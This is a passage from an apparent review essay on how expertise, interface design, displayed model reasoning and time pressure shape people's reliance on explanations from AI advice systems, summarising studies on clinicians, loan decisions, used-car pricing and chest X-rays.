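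We would expect this pattern if experts compare an explanation with what they already know. But expertise may not have caused the difference, since clinicians and laypeople also differ in age, education and experience of being responsible for patients. Clinicians' resistance is also only good when they are right.

### Do explanations stop helping as people learn more?

Instruction that helps beginners can hinder people who know more. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. For example, a worked solution may keep a new algebra student from getting lost, but a student who can already solve the equation has to read steps she doesn't need and match them with her own method, which takes effort and may confuse her.

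AI explanations might work the same way. A note on what a P wave is could help a student but waste a cardiologist's time. To test this, researchers would have to give people at different levels of expertise the same AI advice, with and without an explanation, and see whether the benefit of the explanation shrinks or becomes a loss as expertise rises. Finding that novices like explanations more than experts do would not be enough. Everyone in the experiments by Ford and Keane and by Cabitza and colleagues saw explanations, so neither study can measure the benefit of adding them.

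In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Explanations improved their average accuracy (*p* = 0.013, 76 participants). The correlation between each dermatologist's improvement and self-reported expertise in dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, was −0.08 (*p* = 0.55, 61 participants). If the benefit of explanations reversed as expertise increased, the correlation would be clearly negative.

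This counts against a strong reversal among dermatologists, but a moderate one is still possible. With 61 people, a rough margin of error runs from −0.3 to 0.2, and individual improvements are noisy, which tends to hide any relationship. The reversal effect is also about the difference between people who need the guidance and people who don't, and even the least experienced participant was a dermatologist, so we would learn more from running the same test with medical students.

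### Practice with the system and belief in oneself

Experts may also form their opinion of a system differently from novices. Ford and Keane describe an experiment in which Nourani, King and Ragan varied whether people saw an AI's correct answers or its mistakes first. Domain experts who saw correct answers first ended up trusting the AI more than experts who saw mistakes first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the AI's accuracy even after seeing several errors. Presumably only the experts could recognise the early mistakes.

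This makes the ECG result more surprising. Cabitza and colleagues began with five correct diagnoses and correct explanations to avoid creating needless distrust. If specialists are sensitive to first impressions, this should have raised their trust, but the residents' trust rose significantly instead. The specialists may have changed their minds when the errors came later. They were asked about trust only at the beginning and the end, so the results cannot show when anyone's opinion changed.

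People can reject advice without having real expertise. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured how good people thought they were with money. The analysis covered 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and its reasoning, and could then change their choice. The recommendations were always sound, but the participants never learned this.

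In the group that received advice on every decision, people who rated themselves as highly skilled switched to the AI's recommendation 38.2% of the time over the last two decisions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Some refusals were reasonable, because each problem had two equally good answers, and if someone had already picked one, the AI recommended the other. The difference in acceptance was smaller, but remained, after the researchers accounted for whether the first choice had been good.

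The researchers also tested whether less advice would make self-described experts more receptive. They told a second group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and withheld its advice on two earlier decisions chosen at random. In this group, self-described experts accepted 53.3% of the final recommendations, 15 percentage points more than those who had received advice every time. The others accepted 68.1%, about five points less than with constant advice, but this drop was not significant. The two effects differed significantly (*p* = 0.016).

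Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who trust their own judgement find it tiring to keep reconciling it with someone else's. In the group that always received advice, participants became less likely to accept it over the session, even though it stayed good. The effort of reconciling the two judgements resembles that of the algebra student who has to match a worked solution with her own method. But the study does not test the expertise reversal effect, because the researchers withheld the recommendation together with its explanation, and withholding only the explanation might produce a different result.

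The researchers randomised the advice but only measured self-rated skill, so they cannot say that people reject advice because they believe they are experts. People who rate themselves as experts may also know more about finance, be more stubborn or be less willing to revise an answer for a small payment. The experiment does show that people who would all count as laypeople in most studies can respond very differently to the same advice and reasons.

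### What clinicians asked for

Experts cannot always say what they want from an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a team in Norway that was building a system to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of the infant moving. The developers asked clinicians which explanations would make them trust the system, but the clinicians could not say. One described her own diagnoses as partly a gut feeling.

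The team showed three clinicians the model's predictions for real infants, without explanations, and noted what they asked. For the first infant, the prediction matched the clinicians' view and none of them was curious about it. For the second, the model predicted a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them wanted to know what in the video the prediction was based on, to check whether the model's reasoning matched their own.

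The developers then noticed how the clinicians settled disagreements among themselves. When only one of them saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video, she didn't explain her reasons in words but replayed the same ten seconds until her colleagues saw the signs too. This gave the team the idea for a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts with the highest risk.

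The clinicians soon began using the graph when judging predictions. In one case, the model gave an overall risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

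The developers had expected a demand for technical explanations such as SHAP. In interviews, several said that they wanted to know which patterns the model had found because they felt responsible for its predictions, and they had assumed that the clinicians wanted the same. The engineer and the radiologist with the heatmap would differ in a similar way. People who build a model need to find its faults, while people who use it need to decide about a patient and already have a method for doing so.

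The graph shows when the predicted risk was high but not why, and domain expertise may make this weakness worse. For the third infant, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, where the risk rose, and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that a fist alone is usually a coincidence, so they were not concerned. But nothing in the graph showed that the fist had caused the rise. The clinicians supplied that reason themselves, and one remarked that she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw.

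Sporsem and colleagues show that these clinicians were willing to use the system, but do not show that it improved their diagnoses. To protect the infants, the team revealed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The study covered nine infants and three clinicians at one hospital, and the clinicians agreed with the model in most cases. A larger study could include predictions the researchers know are wrong and count how often clinicians find a reason to believe them.

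### Knowing how models work

An explanation's technical form can hide its limits from people without AI expertise. In the loan example, a data scientist who knows SHAP would see the contribution of 0 for the existing loan and ask what the loan was compared with. The applicant would probably think her existing loan did not matter.

Technical knowledge can also create false expectations. *Sensible AI* (2022), which applies theories of how people make sense of events to AI explanations, points out that people with different machine-learning backgrounds expect different things. They may then use explanations too much or too little. A data scientist who has used a tool for years may trust its charts without checking that it suits a new model. Another who has seen the tool fail may ignore a chart that would have revealed a fault.

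In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) noticed in their own case study that people familiar with the technical side of computing perceived explanations differently from people who were not, especially in how confident and how understandable the explanations seemed. This observation came from qualitative data, and they treat it as a question for further research. They suggest showing the same explanation to related groups, such as engineers of self-driving cars and people who ride in them.

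Comparing engineers of self-driving cars with riders would show whether the groups differ, but not whether AI expertise is the reason. The engineers also know more about cars, may have a stake in the product and have seen it fail many times. An experimenter could isolate the effect of AI expertise by teaching a randomly chosen half of the riders how the explanation method works. Like the information that Dikmen and Burns gave to investors, a short lesson would provide much less expertise than a career, but the experimenter could attribute a difference between the two halves to the lesson.

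### Personal traits and personalised explanations

Despite these differences between users, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, doubt that it is worthwhile to profile each lay user and adapt explanations to the profile. They asked 149 people to check a system that labels internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each label, the system highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most and showed their weights in a bar chart. People had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could and correct the system where they disagreed.

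The researchers then tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted how much people engaged with the task, how well they thought they understood the system, how well they actually understood it, and how much they trusted it. The test of actual understanding had 12 questions and a maximum score of 15 points.

Nimmo and colleagues found that experience with AI predicted none of the four outcomes. Only age and openness to new ideas reliably predicted actual understanding, and both predicted lower scores. Someone 30 years older scored about two points lower on average. Age and personality together explained only about 11% of the differences in scores. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different. They doubt the result for openness because their short questionnaire measures that trait poorly.

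The finding about AI experience applies only to people with little experience. Participants rated themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, but nobody gave a rating above 6 and the average was about 3. Each extra point on that scale was associated with a change in test score that, within the margin of error, could be anywhere from roughly 0.6 points lower to 0.3 points higher. If the same trend continued, someone who rated herself six points higher could score anywhere from 3.5 points lower to 2 points higher. The study therefore provides little evidence about engineers. It also measured perceived AI expertise rather than testing participants' knowledge.

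Domain expertise played little part in the study, since almost any fluent speaker can recognise an insult. The researchers deliberately chose a task for laypeople. Because it did not require the kind of knowledge that mattered in the numeral experiment, the results do not contradict Ford and Keane.

Predicting a user's score is also different from predicting whether that user benefits from an explanation. Everyone in the toxicity study saw the highlighted words, so their scores alone can't show who benefited from them. Suppose that experienced users would score four points higher than beginners without explanations, but that explanations raise beginners' scores by two points and lower experienced users' scores by two. Both groups would then have the same score, and experience would seem not to matter. To find out whether explanations should depend on expertise, researchers have to vary the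 explanations that users at each level see.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, studied another trait, need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It differs from expertise, since someone can enjoy thinking hard and know nothing about credit. They reanalysed two experiments with 242 participants in total, one on loan applications and one on job applications. Some participants saw how each input had contributed to one prediction, while others saw a more general account of the model's logic, such as a rule.

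When the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, people with a low need for cognition were less likely to copy its answer if they saw the explanations of single predictions rather than the general accounts. The effect was reversed for people with a high need for cognition. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking study the contributions closely enough to find them persuasive, while others just notice that something looks odd. Cau and Spano did not test either idea.

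The result is tentative because it comes from 133 decisions, the test for a difference between the two kinds of people only just reached significance (*p* = 0.041), and the trait, unlike the explanations, was not randomised. If the result holds up, it would be awkward for designers, because detailed explanations would mislead the people who seem best suited to them.

Creating a profile also takes users' time. Nimmo and colleagues argue that nobody will want to fill in a long questionnaire for a system they use once, and that researchers still do not know what an explanation for, say, an older user should look like. They would start with the larger differences between groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. Even there, a designer tailoring explanations would have to show that each group does better with its own version than with another group's.

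## How the interface changes the judgement

A bank that gives each group of users its own explanation still has to decide how to display it on screen. The refused applicant's feature attribution, for example, compares her with the average applicant and consists of three numbers: −10 points for income, −12 for her account balance and 0 for her existing loan. The bank could show them as a bar chart, with two bars pointing left and an empty row for the loan. It could put them in a sentence: "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 10 points for your income and 12 for your balance, and your existing loan made no difference." Or it could let her ask about them in a chat window. If she asked why the bank had refused her, the reply might mention only her balance, and she would learn about her income if she asked what else had counted.

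### Where the explanation ends

The chart, the sentence and the chat are interfaces to the same explanation if a patient reader could get the same facts from each. Changing the colour of the bars therefore changes only the interface. If the sentence includes the words "compared with the average applicant" and the chart doesn't, replacing the chart with the sentence also changes the explanation. A chat reply that adds "try to save a little more each month" changes the explanation too, because the three numbers contain no advice.

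Researchers can attribute a difference in judgements to the interface only if they keep the content the same, and many of the studies below did not. A bank that only wants to know whether a chart or a chat works better can still compare them as they are.

An interface can change four aspects of an explanation. It can change the format, such as bars, words or highlighted text, and the amount the reader sees at once. It can change the order, for example whether a loan officer makes her own decision before or after she sees the model's advice. It can also change the interactivity, such as whether the reader can ask a question or change an input and watch the result. The chat window changes all four, because it replaces bars with words, shows one fact at a time, starts with the balance and lets the applicant ask questions. If she understood the chat better than the chart, nobody could tell which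 change had helped her.

Studies of advice also need a measure that separates better judgement from more agreement. A simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, is the share of right advice people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. In the invented case of the loan officers, those who saw only the advice followed 75% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong, a difference of 25 points. Those who also saw the formula followed 95% and 90%, a difference of 5 points. They made more correct decisions but were much worse at telling right advice from wrong.

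### Cognitive fit

Cognitive fit theory (Vessey, 1991) explains why format might matter even when the facts stay the same. It holds that performance depends on how well the presentation of information matches the task. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) applies the theory to AI explanations. Readers form a mental picture of the problem from both the task and the display. They can work from that picture directly if the two match, but otherwise they must first convert the information into a form they can use, which takes effort and leads to mistakes.

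Vessey originally studied graphs and tables. Neither is better in general. If the applicant wants to know which input lowered her score the most, she only has to find the longest bar in the bar chart. If she wants to know how close she would come to approval with an average balance, she needs the numbers, which show that she would score 50 + 12 = 62, eight points short. With an unlabelled chart, she would have to estimate a bar's length and convert it into points.

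A researcher who tries several displays on one task and then says that the most successful one had the best fit has not tested cognitive fit theory, because the fit was inferred from the result. A test would use two displays and two tasks, and predict in advance that one display will do better on the first task and the other on the second. Haag's meta-analysis found that explanation type alone did not significantly change the effect on performance. Cognitive fit theory predicts this, because each type should suit some tasks and not others, but so does the simpler view that type makes little difference.

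How useful a display is also depends on the task it is meant to support. The two-feature apartment formula worked well for showing why the model made a prediction, but badly for judging whether the model was right.

### Pictures, highlights and narratives

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's suggestions to radiologists and other physicians reading chest X-rays. Local explanations marked the important area on the patient's image, while global explanations compared the image with typical examples of the disease. Physicians were more accurate with local explanations when the AI was right. They also accepted its suggestions more quickly with these explanations, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

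This is evidence that local explanations make advice easier to accept, not that they help physicians recognise bad advice. A marked area fits the radiologist's usual task of looking for abnormalities in particular places, which might explain the speed. But one display shows where the AI found something and the other shows what the disease usually looks like, so the result cannot separate the effect of format from that of content.

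The content changes even more in Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They used two kinds of explanation for a system that detects fake online reviews. One highlighted the words that had most influenced the system, and the other was a short narrative written by a language model. To design the narratives, the researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake review. The interviewees looked for details of a real experience, a coherent story, believable emotions and a plausible motive, so the researchers told the language model to refer to such cues.

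The 166 participants rated the narratives better than the highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for their decisions. Naveed and colleagues do not claim that the comparison was like for like. Highlighted words may seem arbitrary because real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, whereas the narratives discussed what readers already considered important.

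If the detector relies on word statistics but the narrative discusses believable emotions, the narrative may be plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg considered the worst case. Higher ratings for trust and persuasiveness would then be a warning sign. To find out whether the narratives help people tell the detector's correct classifications from its mistakes, researchers would have to show participants narratives for misclassified reviews and count how often they noticed the error.

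In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) kept the original display and added text. Their 128 participants saw charts from five explanation methods in seven decision scenarios, with and without a description written by a language model that could read the image. Some of these charts are hard for newcomers to read. One common SHAP chart shows the contributions for a whole dataset as a cloud of dots, and the reader has to work out from their position, colour and crowding which inputs matter, in which direction and how much.

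The descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales (both *p* < 0.001). Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and the gain was largest for people who had seen the fewest such explanations before. This fits the idea that a description does some of the interpreting for readers who cannot yet do it themselves.

The language model also received background information about each chart, so its text could add facts as well as describe the chart. More importantly, both outcomes are self-ratings. Truss and colleagues found that the rise in perceived understanding partly mediated the rise in trust, but they acknowledge that they did not manipulate perceived understanding or test what people had learned. A good description might keep people from drawing unsupported conclusions by stating what the chart leaves out, while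 a careless one might supply such conclusions itself. Xuan and colleagues' "cannot infer" questions could be used to distinguish these cases.

### Advice split by data type

An interface can show more information without any increase in fluency. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that had seen both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

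Three car experts had decided which prices were reasonable, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants followed the AI. Some percentages were calculated from the paper's rounded results.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
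| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points |
| All verdicts, each with explanation | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the fullest, but participants barely improved at telling right advice from wrong. Their scores rose because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right. With the fullest display, they followed 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice. If they behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, the fullest display would lower their scores once the AI was right less than about 47% of the time. Participants would have scored 75% by copying every verdict, so agreeing more often helped here regardless of how well they understood cars.

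When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow more of the AI's right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject less of its wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The AI was equally accurate in both kinds of case, so agreement was not a sign that it was right.

Two appraisers who independently reach the same conclusion are usually more likely to be right. That rule failed here, but participants could not learn this because nobody told them how often the AI had been right. However, a person who follows the rule should also become more cautious when the verdicts conflict, and participants did not. Mishra and colleagues also point out that both verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. The results for wrong advice come from only eight cars with agreeing verdicts and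 eight with conflicting ones, so they may partly reflect those particular cars.

The written explanations raised accuracy by about three points (*p* = 0.025 in a one-sided test). People with explanations followed right advice more often, but how often they rejected wrong advice did not change significantly. The effect on following advice also did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so these results are not clear evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. An explanation of how the AI had reached its verdict gave participants little new evidence about the car.

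### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, changed when people saw the AI's advice and explanation, whereas the changes described so far mostly added something to the screen. In one design, people made their own decision first and could revise it after seeing the advice. In another, they saw the advice only if they asked for it, and in a third, they had to wait for it. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of accepting a suggestion after only a glance.

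The interventions reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation straight away. But people liked them less, and gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. The interventions also helped people with a high need for cognition more than they helped others. An officer who has to think about every application before seeing the model's advice does more work, which is probably why the method helps and also why people dislike it.

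This experiment isolates the effect of the interface better than the comparisons of pictures and narratives, since people could receive the same advice and explanation in each design. But a design that reduces overreliance does not necessarily help people tell right advice from wrong. If it only makes them reluctant to accept any advice, they will reject more right advice too. A bank that wanted to use such a design would have to measure how often its officers rejected each kind. It would also have to consider the low ratings, because officers may find ways around a step that annoys them.

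Asking people for a first answer gives them something to compare with the advice but, unlike the warning about unusual apartments in the earlier experiments, it does not indicate which of the two to doubt. In the loan experiment described next, everyone decided before seeing the AI's advice, and many still gave up correct answers.

### Sliders and conversations

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, studied an algorithm for university admissions. Some people could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others saw a static explanation. The interactive version improved understanding more but took longer. The interface did not affect how much people trusted the algorithm's decisions.

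A slider lets people answer questions that nobody anticipated. The loan applicant could set her balance to $14,000, see that the bank would approve her, and then check whether $13,000 would also be enough. Someone with a slider can also see many more cases than someone with a static display, and spends more time on them. Both may have contributed to Cheng and colleagues' result. They tested whether people understood the algorithm, so the result does not show whether interactivity helps anyone reject bad advice.

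In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) measured how the interface changes people's judgement. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group saw only the advice, while the other four groups could also consult the same five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to the application.

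One of these groups used a dashboard with a tab for each method. Another used a chat in which people chose their questions from menus. A third used the same chat, but it kept returning to the three features the participant had named as most important, so that people would compare their own reasons with the model's. The last group could type any question to a chat assistant, which used a language model to write its explanations of the results.

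| Interface | Wrong first answers changed after right advice | Right first answers kept after wrong advice | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chat about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

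All four groups with explanations were significantly worse than the advice-only group at keeping a right answer, and the language-model chat group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group. Only the menu chat group corrected significantly more wrong answers than the advice-only group. The share of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the language-model chat were practically as accurate as people with advice only, but spent almost three times as long on the study.

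The comparison between the dashboard and the menu chat comes closest to isolating interactivity, since both offered the same explanation methods. Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the two. However, people chose which explanations to open, so they may not have seen the same content. In the language-model chat, the assistant also added its own wording, so the form of interaction was not the only change. The researchers tested this chat as a follow-up outside their preregistered comparison. Each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice, and the measure of kept answers counts only the cases where the person's initial answer was right, so individual scores are very rough.

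He and colleagues state in their summary that conversation can improve understanding compared with a dashboard, but their tests found no significant improvement. People using the language-model chat scored significantly worse on an "objective" measure of understanding, which compared the features they said had influenced their own decisions with the features SHAP ranked highest for the model. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would therefore score low. The evidence of overreliance is firmer because it comes from people giving up correct answers.

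He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand the system better than they do. A long conversation could well have this effect. Alternatively, people may have been reluctant to conclude that they had wasted several minutes asking the assistant about its reasons. The experiment does not distinguish between these accounts.

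### Displayed reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers introduced the steps to improve the answers, but products now often show them, or a summary of them, as if they explained the result. Researchers have found that the steps do not always match what determined the answer.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display invites people to defer to the model. Phrases such as "I first assume" and "upon reconsidering" resemble a person thinking, which makes the model seem like something that could make a judgement on someone's behalf. Lack and colleagues do not think this is enough to make people defer, since everyone knows people whose advice they would not take, even though those people can think. Users must also believe that the model knows better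 than they do. Lack and colleagues conclude that users should not ask models for reasons at all.

Their argument, which does not rest on an experiment, would be strongest if displayed reasoning made people accept more wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using high-school graduates and difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The questions were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but familiar enough for them to follow an explanation. Each group had about 25 people.

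| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided arguments did. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. The result for the full reasoning doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only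 two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

The paper measures "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. People who saw the two-sided arguments were the least likely to accept an answer when it was wrong. That could matter more than overall accuracy where wrong answers can do serious harm.

None of these differences is firmly established. Full reasoning improved discrimination by only about one and a half standard errors compared with no explanation, according to a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent. The texts also differed in content as well as presentation. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that displayed reasoning necessarily misleads.

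One possible reason is that readers can sometimes see that the reasoning is bad. Participants rated the full reasoning as unhelpful in 43.5% of cases, and in those cases they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, most of which were wrong. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7%. They gave these ratings after judging the answers, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. If the effect is real, products that show tidy summaries for readability could be hiding confusion that would have warned the reader.

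In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people can find mistakes in the reasoning steps themselves. They prompted a language model to solve problems in six formats, planted errors in some of the solutions, and asked fifty people to find them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a plan followed by its execution, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. With a format that divided the problem into smaller ones, they located 90.5% but raised the most false alarms (20.8%).

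People distinguished sound steps from faulty ones best in the plain format. Lim and colleagues' suggestion that people preferred the wrong format is less clearly supported. The planned format won the overall vote by 13 to 11, but people rated the plain steps easiest to understand and said they would rely on them most. Each person judged each format for errors only once, so the gap in false alarms between the planned and plain formats could come down to about three judgements.

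Each format also came from a different prompt, which changed the solutions' wording and detail as well as their layout. For factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats, so the formats were not all tested in the same way. A cleaner design would use one solution and add or remove only the headings that mark the plan and the subproblems.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone of the reasoning, which is closer to changing only the format. They showed 800 people reasoning about moral situations that contained planted contradictions, omissions or invented details. A confident tone made people scrutinise the reasoning less, but hardly changed how much they said they trusted it or how often they agreed with the conclusion. People also tended to trust the reasoning when they agreed with the conclusion, even if the reasoning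 was flawed.

Length is harder to vary by itself. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) cut the model's original reasoning down to the first adequate reason for the brief version. The original was too long to read, so for the extensive version a language model wrote a new text with three reasons, in the first person, as though it were working out the decision at that moment. The two versions differ in length, number of reasons and style, any of which could cause a difference in people's reactions.

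### Fluent text as persuasion and as help

The strongest evidence that fluent text mainly persuades comes from the loan experiment, in which people who talked to a language model gave up most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The experiments on used cars and on confident reasoning provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

The evidence of a benefit to non-specialists comes partly from ratings that Truss and colleagues collected, but Palod and colleagues' results are more useful here. When participants said they did not know how to solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation, slightly worse than guessing. They judged 58.9% correctly with the full reasoning, 57.0% with a summary and 56.7% with two-sided arguments, but only 51.2% with a one-sided argument. These groups are small, but Palod and colleagues measured correct judgements, which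 participants were paid to make, rather than whether participants felt they had understood.

The two sets of results are compatible if text helps when readers can check it. Someone who could not solve a physics problem may still notice that one line does not follow from the line before. A loan officer who reads a fluent account of why the model weighted an applicant's income learns about the model, but not much about whether the applicant will repay. Mishra and colleagues suggest something similar about the cars, citing Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are most useful when people can use them to confirm or reject the answer. The highlighted paths that helped people solve hard mazes also fit this explanation.

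Evidence that people can look up may also help, with a similar limitation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify a language model's wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust although the sources gave little support. A link is useful only to readers who follow it and read the source, and is just another sign of authority to everyone else.

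This account is still a guess, because the experiments differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems as well as their texts. A direct test would vary fluency and checkability separately. Loan officers could receive AI advice, half of it wrong, with explanations in either polished or plain text. In each style, some explanations would point to a fact the officers could verify in the application, and others would only describe the model's weighting. If persuasion comes from fluency, polished text should lead officers to accept more wrong advice even when they can check the facts. If the problem is that people have nothing to check, the verifiable fact should help them reject wrong advice in either style.

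Until someone runs such a test, the safer use of model-written text is to help people read a chart they would otherwise misunderstand. When the text accompanies advice, a designer should test how it affects people's judgement of wrong advice before relying on its good ratings. Two-sided arguments are a promising form for such text. Evidence for them comes from Palod and colleagues' small experiment and from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which found that explaining why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced overreliance on a language model.

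## How time pressure changes the judgement

People can use an explanation to catch an AI's mistake only if they have time to check the explanation. A loan officer with ten minutes for an application can compare the AI's reasons with the applicant's bank statements, but if she has thirty seconds, she may notice only that the AI gave reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesised in 2017 that time affects which explanation works best, and researchers have since run several experiments in which people hurry while an AI advises them. Most of these experiments gave everybody the same kind of explanation, so they show more about how people in a hurry use advice than about which explanation suits them.

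### Kinds of time constraint

The officer could spend little time on the explanation for several reasons. She may have to decide within, say, thirty seconds. A timer may count down the same thirty seconds, but she can carry on afterwards. She may have no timer but a heavy workload, with a ringing phone and forty other applications. Or she may have plenty of time and choose to spend only four seconds on the explanation.

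Researchers sometimes combine a time limit with financial pressure, which is a separate kind of stress. If a bank pays an employee a bonus only for correct decisions made within thirty seconds, she has a reason to hurry, but deducting money for each mistake gives her a reason to slow down.

An officer who chooses to spend four seconds can look for longer when something seems odd, unlike one with a four-second deadline. A result about one kind of time constraint may therefore not hold for another.

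### Short explanations and early stopping

In the decision-set experiments by Lage and colleagues, people handled extra cognitive chunks by taking more time, about 24 seconds more for five chunks than for one. An officer with a 20-second deadline doesn't have that extra time, so she would have to skip part of the longer explanation or guess. She could still finish reading a one-line counterfactual. The short explanation might therefore work better under a deadline, even if the long one works better without one.

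A deadline may also make people stay closer to the AI's suggestion. On one account of anchoring, people start from the first number they see and adjust away from it with effort, so they stop too soon when they are in a hurry. Suppose a model prices an apartment at $1.5 million, and a buyer who thought it through would settle on $900,000. If she adjusts by $20,000 a second, she needs 30 seconds to get there. With a ten-second limit, she stops at $1.3 million. Someone who starts from her own estimate and adjusts towards the model's would also stop early, but closer to her own number. The effect of a deadline may therefore depend on whether people see the AI's answer before they make their own estimate.

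### Prescribing medicine to aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested both orders. They adapted the alien puzzles from Lage and colleagues so that participants acted as doctors and prescribed one medicine to each sick alien. All the necessary rules were on the screen.

In one puzzle, the alien is thirsty, is vomiting, and has bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under the rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with thirst, bloating and a migraine calls for tranquillisers. This treatment uses four of the five symptoms. Vitamins also fit the rules but use only three. Tranquillisers are therefore the best answer and score 1, vitamins are acceptable and score 0.5, and every other medicine scores 0.

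The AI recommended a medicine and explained its choice with an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure for tranquillisers. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With these scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, its average accuracy was 0.70.

Participants can easily stop checking too early when the AI recommends a second-best medicine. If it recommends vitamins, a participant can follow the explanation, confirm that vitamins fit the rules and move on. She will discover that tranquillisers are better only if she also checks the other medicines.

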